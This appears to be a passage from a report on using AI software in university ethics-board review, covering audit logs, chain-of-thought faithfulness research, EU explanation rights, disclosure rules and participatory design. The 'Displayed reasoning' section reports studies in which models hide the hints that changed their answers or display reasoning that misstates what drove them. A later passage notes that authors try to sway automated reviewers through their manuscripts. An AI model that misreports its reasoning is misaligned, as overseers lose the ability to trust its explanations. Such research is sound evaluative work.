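The office has to save the report when the software produces it, because running the model again later may give a different text and the vendor may have replaced the model by then. The two rounds of opinions separate the effect of the report from the effect of the discussion. In this case five members changed their minds, all because of the discussion. If a year of entries showed that members' opinions regularly moved towards the report before they met, the software would have more influence than the notice suggests.

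None of this shows how well the tool works. To show that, the office has to publish test results for each type of fault, with the number of false alarms and the version tested. If the results showed that the tool found nine out of ten missing consent statements but only two out of ten local risks, the board would know not to be reassured when a report lists no local risks. The board could not learn this from a single accuracy figure, like Arlington's 69%.

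### Displayed reasoning as an explanation

An office might share the model's displayed reasoning to save work. The Chat-IRB paper gives such reasoning some weight. In the later interview about the proposal by Porsdam Mann and colleagues, Seah says he thinks it helps users spot invented facts and errors of logic, but he warns against treating it as a "panacea for explainability".

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out what displayed reasoning would need to count as an explanation. Reasoning is faithful if the relevant information in the prompt reaches the answer through the written steps, and unfaithful if that information bypasses them. Suppose a report gives four reasons for approving a study, but the recommendation changes when the office deletes the name of a famous co-investigator. The reasons may all be sound, but a reader would not learn from them that the name made the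 difference.

Researchers test for such shortcuts by planting a hint in a question and checking whether a model that changes its answer mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied this test to 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The overall rate was 53.9% for hints that appealed to someone's opinion. Training methods and model family predicted the rate better than model size did.

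A keyword count suggested that the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. A board that received only the final report would therefore miss most of these mentions. These figures are rough. In earlier work, Young found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. An office could run its own version of this test by adding a line to some archived protocols saying that a senior professor considers the study low-risk, then counting how many of the recommendations that change mention the professor.

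Even when every relevant factor appears in the text, readers may not be able to tell which ones mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this for maths problems. They cut a model's reasoning off just before a given step and let the model finish 50 times, then did the same from just after the step. The importance of the step is

importance = P(same final answer, with the step) − P(same final answer, without it)

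In one solution, the model wrote twice that it might have made an error. The first remark made no difference, but the second, similar remark raised the probability from about 52% to 94%, an importance of 0.42. Du and colleagues then asked other language models to identify the important steps from the text. Capable models beat a simple baseline but fell far short of what was possible. Extra training helped a lot when the final answer was wrong, but much less when it was right.

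The models that produced the reasoning were small and no human readers took the test, so the results may not apply to a board member reading a report from a current model. But they show that clearly written reasoning is weak evidence of what caused a model's answer. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) also describes how a model can correct a mistake internally but leave it in the displayed steps, so an auditor could conclude that a correct answer depended on an error.

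Seah's qualified view therefore seems about right. Members can treat displayed reasoning as an argument to check. If a report cites a policy that does not exist, a member who notices has found a real mistake, whether or not the citation influenced the recommendation. The office should keep the reasoning in the log, but should not send it to the sociologist as the explanation of her rejection.

### The EU Court on explanations

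In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The firm told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that heard her case, the information she received also showed that her credit was very good, which contradicted the assessment that led to the refusal.

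In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people subject to automated decisions a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible enough for them to contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is sufficient. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result.

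This suggestion is useful to a board because it does not rely on the reasoning the software displays. The office can change one fact in the protocol, such as replacing focus groups with individual interviews, run the software several times and see whether the recommendation changes. That would explain only the software's recommendation. The board explains its own decision in the letter, in the sentence about what it would consider instead.

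Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a firm making this claim must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests case by case. It rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. A university buying review software could get similar protection from a contract that lets it show the vendor's instructions and test results to an independent auditor.

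The right has the same limits as Article 22, so even in Europe it would probably help a grant applicant scored by software more than the sociologist. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* connects the ruling to the SCHUFA judgment. Together, the two decisions suggest that a panel that nearly always followed such a score might owe the applicant an explanation, even though the panel formally voted.

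### Disclosure rules and compliance

Academic publishing has the most experience with disclosure rules, and authors mostly ignore them. He and Bu (2026), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-Assisted Academic Writing*, studied 5,114 journals and found that 70% had AI policies, most of which required disclosure. Authors' use of AI rose sharply, with no significant difference between journals with and without a policy. That comparison is a slightly unfair test of disclosure rules, which are meant to reveal AI use and not necessarily to reduce it.

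According to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI use*, He and Bu found that only 76 of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023 declared AI use. The rate had reached 0.43% by early 2025, but there was still only one declaration for every 40 papers with statistical signs of AI use. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use and What Publishers Should Not Do* (2026) contrasts such low disclosure rates with the 62% of researchers who report having used AI at some point in their work.

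Disclosure at submission may be higher. According to a news report reposted by Awesome Capital (2026), the share of submissions to BMJ journals that declared AI use rose from 4.5% to 7.3% between April and October 2024. Nearly a third of the authors who declared AI use in that study did not name the tool. *PNAS*, which published He and Bu's study, asks for the tool's name and version, according to Manusights' *PNAS AI Policy*.

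Some undisclosed AI use may be within the rules. In *AI policies fail to reduce undisclosed AI use*, Bradford quotes a critic, Glynn, who wants publishers to drop exemptions for "light editing" because nobody knows where it ends. An IRB could avoid this problem by asking applicants about particular tasks, such as whether a model wrote the section on risks.

For its 2026 meeting, the ICLR conference required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of language models. In November 2025, Pangram Labs, which sells AI-detection software, estimated that AI had written about a fifth of the conference's reviews in full. The estimate does not show how many of those reviewers had disclosed their use of AI.

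Disclosure is easier when the institution runs the tool itself. In its *Overview of the AI Review System*, AAAI told authors in advance how the AI review would work and assured them that the provider would not keep their papers or train on them. Authors could write a rebuttal for the human reviewers to read, though the system would not revise its review. AAAI also promised a public report on the pilot, which Biswas and colleagues later supplied. However, authors had no stated way to answer the AI summary of the reviews and discussion that senior committee members received after the discussion had ended.

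Hosseini and colleagues argue that disclosure by applicants does not solve the main problem for IRBs. For a paper, it may be enough that an author declares AI help and remains responsible for the work. But an ethics application is also supposed to show that the researchers have thought about the risks, which a declaration cannot do. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that applicants attach the AI output when it contributes more than definitions, grammar and readability. A board could also phone the applicant and ask what she would do if two participants recognised each other, which would probably reveal more about her thinking than a declaration would.

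### What openness costs

Telling people that AI was used can lower their trust even when the work is no worse, as the raters in Livaudais and Iourovitski's experiment showed. In 2025 Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments in which people had less trust in others who disclosed using AI. They also found that trust fell further when someone else exposed the use, so an office that keeps quiet risks losing more trust. Some loss of trust is reasonable, since applicants cannot know whether members still read the files. Publishing performance figures alongside the notice gives applicants a better basis for deciding how much to trust the review.

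Confidentiality limits what a board can publish. A log entry about nurses at a town's only hospital could identify them even without their names. But secrecy also hides mistakes. Hosseini and colleagues point out that readers can find errors in a published paper and force a retraction, whereas nobody outside the process sees an IRB's files or decisions. The more a board has to keep private, the more it needs an auditor who can read the full log. The board could also test its software on invented protocols and publish them with the results.

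Applicants may also learn to word their protocols so that the software doesn't flag them. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 protocols have a serious fault and the software flags 160 of them, with no false alarms. Of the 840 that pass, 40 are faulty, or about 5%. Now suppose every applicant runs the same software before submitting. Half of those with a flagged fault fix it, and the other half reword the protocol until the flag disappears. All 1,000 protocols then pass, and 120 of them are faulty, or 12%. The studies are safer overall because applicants have fixed 80 faults, but a clean report gives the board much weaker evidence that a protocol is sound. Hosseini and colleagues also worry that a model may be too favourable to applications written with a model from the same company.

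Some authors have tried to influence automated reviewers through the manuscripts they submit, and AAAI tested its system against known attempts. Authors submitting to AAAI could read about the stages of the review but could not run their papers through the system beforehand. An IRB could take a similar approach. It should publish its ethical standards in full, because it wants applicants to write with them in mind, but keep its test files private and replace them regularly. If it offers applicants a checking tool, it should not count a clean result from that tool as evidence that a study is safe.

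## Participatory development

Participatory development means building a system with the people who will use it or be judged by it, and giving them some power over the result. Someone decides which faults an office's review software looks for, and how cautious it is, before the office publishes test results. In ethics review, for example, nurses who have taken part in studies could help decide whether the software treats gossip as a risk.

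The practice goes back to Scandinavian workplaces. In the early 1970s the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with Norway's Iron and Metal Workers' Union so that its members could assess new computer systems and bargain over them with employers. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) links these early experiments to a commitment to democracy. It distinguishes participants in design, who help set the system's goals, from research subjects, who supply information and have little control over the study.

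Nurses take part in designing an IRB office's software if they can add a fault to the list it checks for, but they only supply data if the office surveys them about privacy and then configures the software as it likes. People can do both at once, and an office that wanted to publish general lessons from its design workshops might need its own board's approval. Participatory design is already familiar in research ethics, since psychiatric researchers, particularly in the UK, involve patients in planning studies.

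### Arnstein's ladder

Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks participation on eight rungs by how much power people have over the outcome. Her examples came from US federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods, on which she had advised the government. On the two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials hold meetings only to win people over or correct their attitudes. The table groups the other six rungs and applies them to an IRB tool.

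| What people get | Arnstein's rungs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Informing | The office tells past participants that it is buying review software |
| A hearing | Consultation, placation | The office asks for their views or gives them advisory seats, then decides by itself |
| A share in the decision | Partnership | The office and a participants' group have to agree on the threshold, and neither can change it alone |
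| Control | Delegated power, citizen control | The participants' group has most of the seats on the body that sets the threshold, or runs the tool itself |

Partnership requires money as well as committee seats. In Philadelphia, a residents' organisation won five of the 11 seats on a committee planning the renewal of its neighbourhood. No plan could go to the city council until the residents had reviewed it and the two sides had resolved their disagreements. The organisation also received more than $20,000 a month, partly to hire its own planners. Of the first 75 cities in the same federal programme, only about 15 shared power to a significant degree, and in all but one of those, residents had forced the city to do so. Past research participants rarely have an organisation that could force a university to share power.

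Arnstein admitted the ladder is a simplification. It treats officials and residents as two uniform blocks, although each contains people who disagree, and she thought a realistic ladder might need 150 rungs. Consultation, one of the lower rungs, can still be useful. Planners in Denver assumed that poor residents needed shopping lessons because local shops overcharged them. When the planners consulted them, residents explained that these shops also gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques. The planners dropped the lessons and agreed to set up credit services.

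### What participants could decide

At least five choices in building an IRB tool depend on values as well as technical skill, and different people can contribute to each.

| Choice | Who should have a strong say | Example from the nurses' focus groups |
|---|---|---|
| Which faults to look for | Past participants, communities, board members | Whether being recognised by a colleague counts as a breach of confidentiality |
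| How bad a missed fault is compared with a false alarm | Past participants, who suffer from missed faults, and researchers, who have to deal with false alarms | How many unnecessary full reviews it is worth holding to prevent one leak |
| The threshold for full-board review | Board members and office staff, once the group has agreed on the costs | 5% or 10% |
| Which cases never to automate | Communities, board members | Studies that recruit from a single small workplace |
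| Whether to build the tool, and whether to keep it | All of these groups | Whether to hire another specialist instead |

If an office signs a contract with a vendor before inviting people to participate, it has already made the last choice, and probably the first. The right to switch the system off also matters, because a group that can only adjust a tool cannot act if it concludes that the tool was a mistake. Participants could ask for more full-board reviews than the Common Rule requires, but they could not agree to fewer.

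*Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) suggests choosing participants separately for each decision, based first on the urgency of their claims, then on their legitimacy, and then on their power. In an IRB, that order would probably put people whom a study could harm ahead of the dean who pays for the software.

### WeBuildAI

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) gave people unusually direct control over an algorithm. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a charity whose volunteers deliver surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers often chose recipients for convenience, and 20% of them got 70% of the donations. Giving more to needier areas could mean longer drives for volunteers, so someone had to decide how to weigh need against distance.

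The researchers recruited 23 staff members, volunteers, donors and employees of recipient organisations. The process had four steps:

1. Each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, which differed in factors such as travel time, poverty rate and time since the last donation. A program learned a model of that person's preferences from the answers.
2. Most also wrote their own scoring rules. Fifteen people completed the whole process and chose between the two versions, with ten preferring the learned model and five their own rules.
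3. For each donation, everyone's model ranked all the possible recipients. With *m* recipients, the one in position *k* on a list received *m* − *k* points, and the system added up the points. This method is called the Borda rule.
4. A dispatcher saw the top 12 recipients, with an explanation of how each group's models had ranked them, and made the choice.

When tested on past donations, the algorithm directed food more fairly than the dispatchers had, without making deliveries less efficient. Participants also said they trusted it. These results are encouraging, but a test on old records cannot show how dispatchers would use the rankings in practice.

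The participants chose to divide voting power unequally. On average, they gave 46% to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Only three staff members took part, so each controlled about 15% of the vote. The people who eat the food had no votes. Lee and colleagues explain that they usually do not know where the food comes from and that the charity had no contact details for them, so employees of the recipient organisations spoke for them.

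An IRB could use the same method by asking people which of two protocols needs the full board more. But eight factors describe a food delivery much better than they would describe a study. The learned models matched between 56% and 94% of a person's choices in new comparisons. One food-pantry director preferred his own rules, which matched 76% of his answers, to a learned model that matched 90%, because he thought policy should rest on principles. Board members who dislike following precedent might well agree with him. A model of a member's past choices also cannot change its ranking in response to a nurse's explanation of how gossip spreads.

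### Smart Check

Amsterdam consulted welfare clients on a more contentious system and then overrode them. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to flag welfare applications for investigation. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find more genuine errors. In autumn 2021 it presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates.

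The council's feedback led the city to use fewer variables and to drop some that could cause bias, such as age. But after six months the council withdrew. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. The council considered the system disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The city carried on with the project. Its first model wrongly flagged migrants and men more often than others, so the developers reweighted the cases in the training data. In a 2023 pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications, the revised model was instead biased against women and Dutch nationals. It also flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved to be flagged. The city ended the pilot that November because of these results, 20 months after the council had asked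 it to stop. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

This was placation on Arnstein's ladder, since the council could advise but the city judged the advice. Elected city councillors had little more influence, because they heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

The project also involved a choice that looked technical. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first model:

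| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first measure and Dutch applicants by the second. The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. That choice is defensible, but welfare applicants have at least as much right to make it as data scientists do.

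The council had warned that the system might discriminate, and in the pilot it did. A veto would have saved the money but would not have made the welfare office fair. The city has gone back to relying on its caseworkers, and its tests showed that they also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Anke van der Vliet, a council member, agrees that the old process was discriminatory. She and other advocates had wanted the city to work on other problems, such as living costs and the constant demand for paperwork.

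### Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County

Allegheny County has used its risk tool since 2016, and its hotline staff often overrode the tool's errors. According to *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), two researchers analysed the ethics of the tool before its launch, and others independently evaluated its effects afterwards.

The staff who used the tool learned much less about it. Interviews and observations at the agency, summarised in *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022), showed that workers had few or no opportunities to learn how the tool worked or how to use it well. The tool predicts long-term risk, while the workers concentrate on whether a child is safe now. The designers meant the two to complement each other, but workers were unsure how to combine them.

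In 2022, Anna Kawakami and colleagues published design interviews with 12 social workers who used the tool. They asked the workers to react to sketches of possible changes. The workers wanted to understand the score and to add what they knew about a family's circumstances. The sketches also led some to question whether similar past cases were a sound basis for judging a new family. An IRB office could run the same exercise in a few afternoons with mock-ups of a preliminary report, ideally before buying anything.

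Such consultation used to be rare in the field. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare* (2020) found that only one of the studies it reviewed had asked child-welfare workers about their concerns and needs.

The Allegheny interviews involved staff, not families. For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) held seven online workshops with 35 people from around the US, mostly parents whom agencies had investigated and people who worked in child welfare. Two workshops were for parents only, to reduce power imbalances. The researchers asked participants whether agencies should use predictive tools at all. Most opposed the current tools. Some suggested software that would instead evaluate the agencies and their workers, or advise teachers and others who must report suspected abuse when a report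 is unnecessary. Others preferred solutions with little or no technology.

Stapleton and colleagues worked independently of any agency, so they could ask such open questions, but no agency had to act on the answers. Parents and teachers in St. Paul, Minnesota, had more effect when they organised and blocked an algorithm meant to identify children at risk of entering the juvenile justice system.

### Review committees and funders

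It is unclear whether any ethics board has built a review tool together with research participants. The best-documented cases involve insiders. For example, IRB staff at Arlington wrote the sorting conditions, and ICLR area chairs were consulted on a mock-up.

A closer parallel comes from grant-making, where *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a procedure in which citizens divide a budget with the help of an algorithm. Before the algorithm runs, they vote online on how much of the money should be allocated by individual votes and how much by projects' ratings in different fields of impact. They also vote on the weight of each field. A research funder could similarly let applicants and patients set the weights of its criteria while experts score the applications. The citizens choose the algorithm's settings but not the algorithm itself, so whoever designs the ballot still has considerable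 power.

### Participation as cover

Mona Sloane and colleagues call the misuse of participation "participation-washing". They distinguish participation as work, such as labelling training data, from participation as consultation and participation as justice, which requires lasting relationships and a real shift in power. A company that offers only the first can still call its process participatory. In 2023 Fernando Delgado and colleagues reviewed research on participatory AI and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. They found that projects mostly consulted people on limited aspects of a design and seldom let them decide what a system was for or whether to build it.

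*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) presents AI systems assembled from parts that different people contribute. The paper argues that contributors have a legitimate claim on how such a system is used, but acknowledges that the researchers, not the contributors, assembled and ran the systems.

Smart Check shows how consultation can make a project appear to have support it lacks, even when officials mean well. The published description of Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the Participation Council with "valuable input" but does not mention that the council wanted the project stopped. An IRB could avoid this by publishing a consulted group's objections in the group's own words, next to the board's reply.

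One reply to the critics is that influence without control can still do some good. Amsterdam's council got age removed from the model, and Denver's residents changed a plan without casting a vote. *Discussing AI and Ethics with Local Communities* (Fontes and Jansen, 2025) argues that public participation lets people deliberate about values and trade-offs, which they can do on any of the middle rungs.

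Some also argue that many people do not want the work that comes with power. WeBuildAI asked for four or five sessions over a year, and eight of the 23 participants dropped out early because their schedules or jobs changed. But *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people also tire of being asked when nothing happens afterwards. Arnstein quotes a woman who complained that the surveyor got three dollars an hour "and my washing doesn't get done that day". An office should therefore pay participants and tell them before they start which decisions they will make.

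### Staff and the public

Staff participation protects the public only where the interests of staff and the public overlap. IRB staff know which questions researchers misread and which faults turn up late, and software built around that knowledge will probably catch more problems. Like the Allegheny workers, they can also correct a tool more easily if they understand it. But a cautious threshold gives staff extra work, and they don't lose their jobs when a nurse's secret gets out. A union might therefore reasonably bargain for a lighter caseload without making participants any safer.

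The public can also take part through representatives. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) reports workshops that included municipal staff, ombudsmen and civil-society groups. The ombudsmen and civil-society groups were chosen for their role in protecting citizens. Participants learned about the city's algorithm register and the system under discussion before they mapped how the system worked, which made it harder for staff to win arguments by knowing more. Lay members play a similar role on an IRB, though they may never have taken part in a study like the ones they review.

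Past participants would bring that experience, but an IRB office, like the food charity, may not have their contact details. Those who volunteer may also be the ones researchers treated well. A nurse who lost her job over gossip from a focus group may want nothing more to do with the university. The board could ask a nurses' union or a patients' group to nominate people. Such an organisation can hold its representatives to account and pay for independent technical advice, the conditions under which Arnstein thought partnerships worked best.

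### When participants disagree

Suppose the board asks five people how many full-board reviews they would accept to catch one serious problem that a single reviewer would miss. Two researchers answer 5 and 10, a board member answers 20, and two past participants answer 40 and 100. An answer of 20 implies a threshold of 1/20, or 5%.

The average answer is 35, which gives a threshold of about 3%. But participants can shift the average by exaggerating. If the last participant answered 1,000 instead of 100, the average would rise to 215 and the threshold would fall below 0.5%. The median, or middle answer, would stay at 20, so nobody gains by overstating their view.

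The median still depends on who participates. If a third researcher, who answers 10, replaces the participant who answered 40, the median falls from 20 to 10 and the threshold rises to 10%. In the earlier example of an office with 700 submissions, that moves 60 studies a year from the full board to a single reviewer. Whoever allocates the seats may therefore have more influence than any participant, so the board should set the number of seats for each group before it knows how people will vote.

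The board could let each group add categories to the list of cases never to automate, without the others' consent. This is better than voting, because a majority could outvote the one community that a type of study puts at risk. Some additions may waste time, but wrongly leaving out a category could hurt someone. To keep the list from taking up all of the board's time, each group could have an allowance of, say, 20 studies a year, which would make it choose the cases it cares about most.
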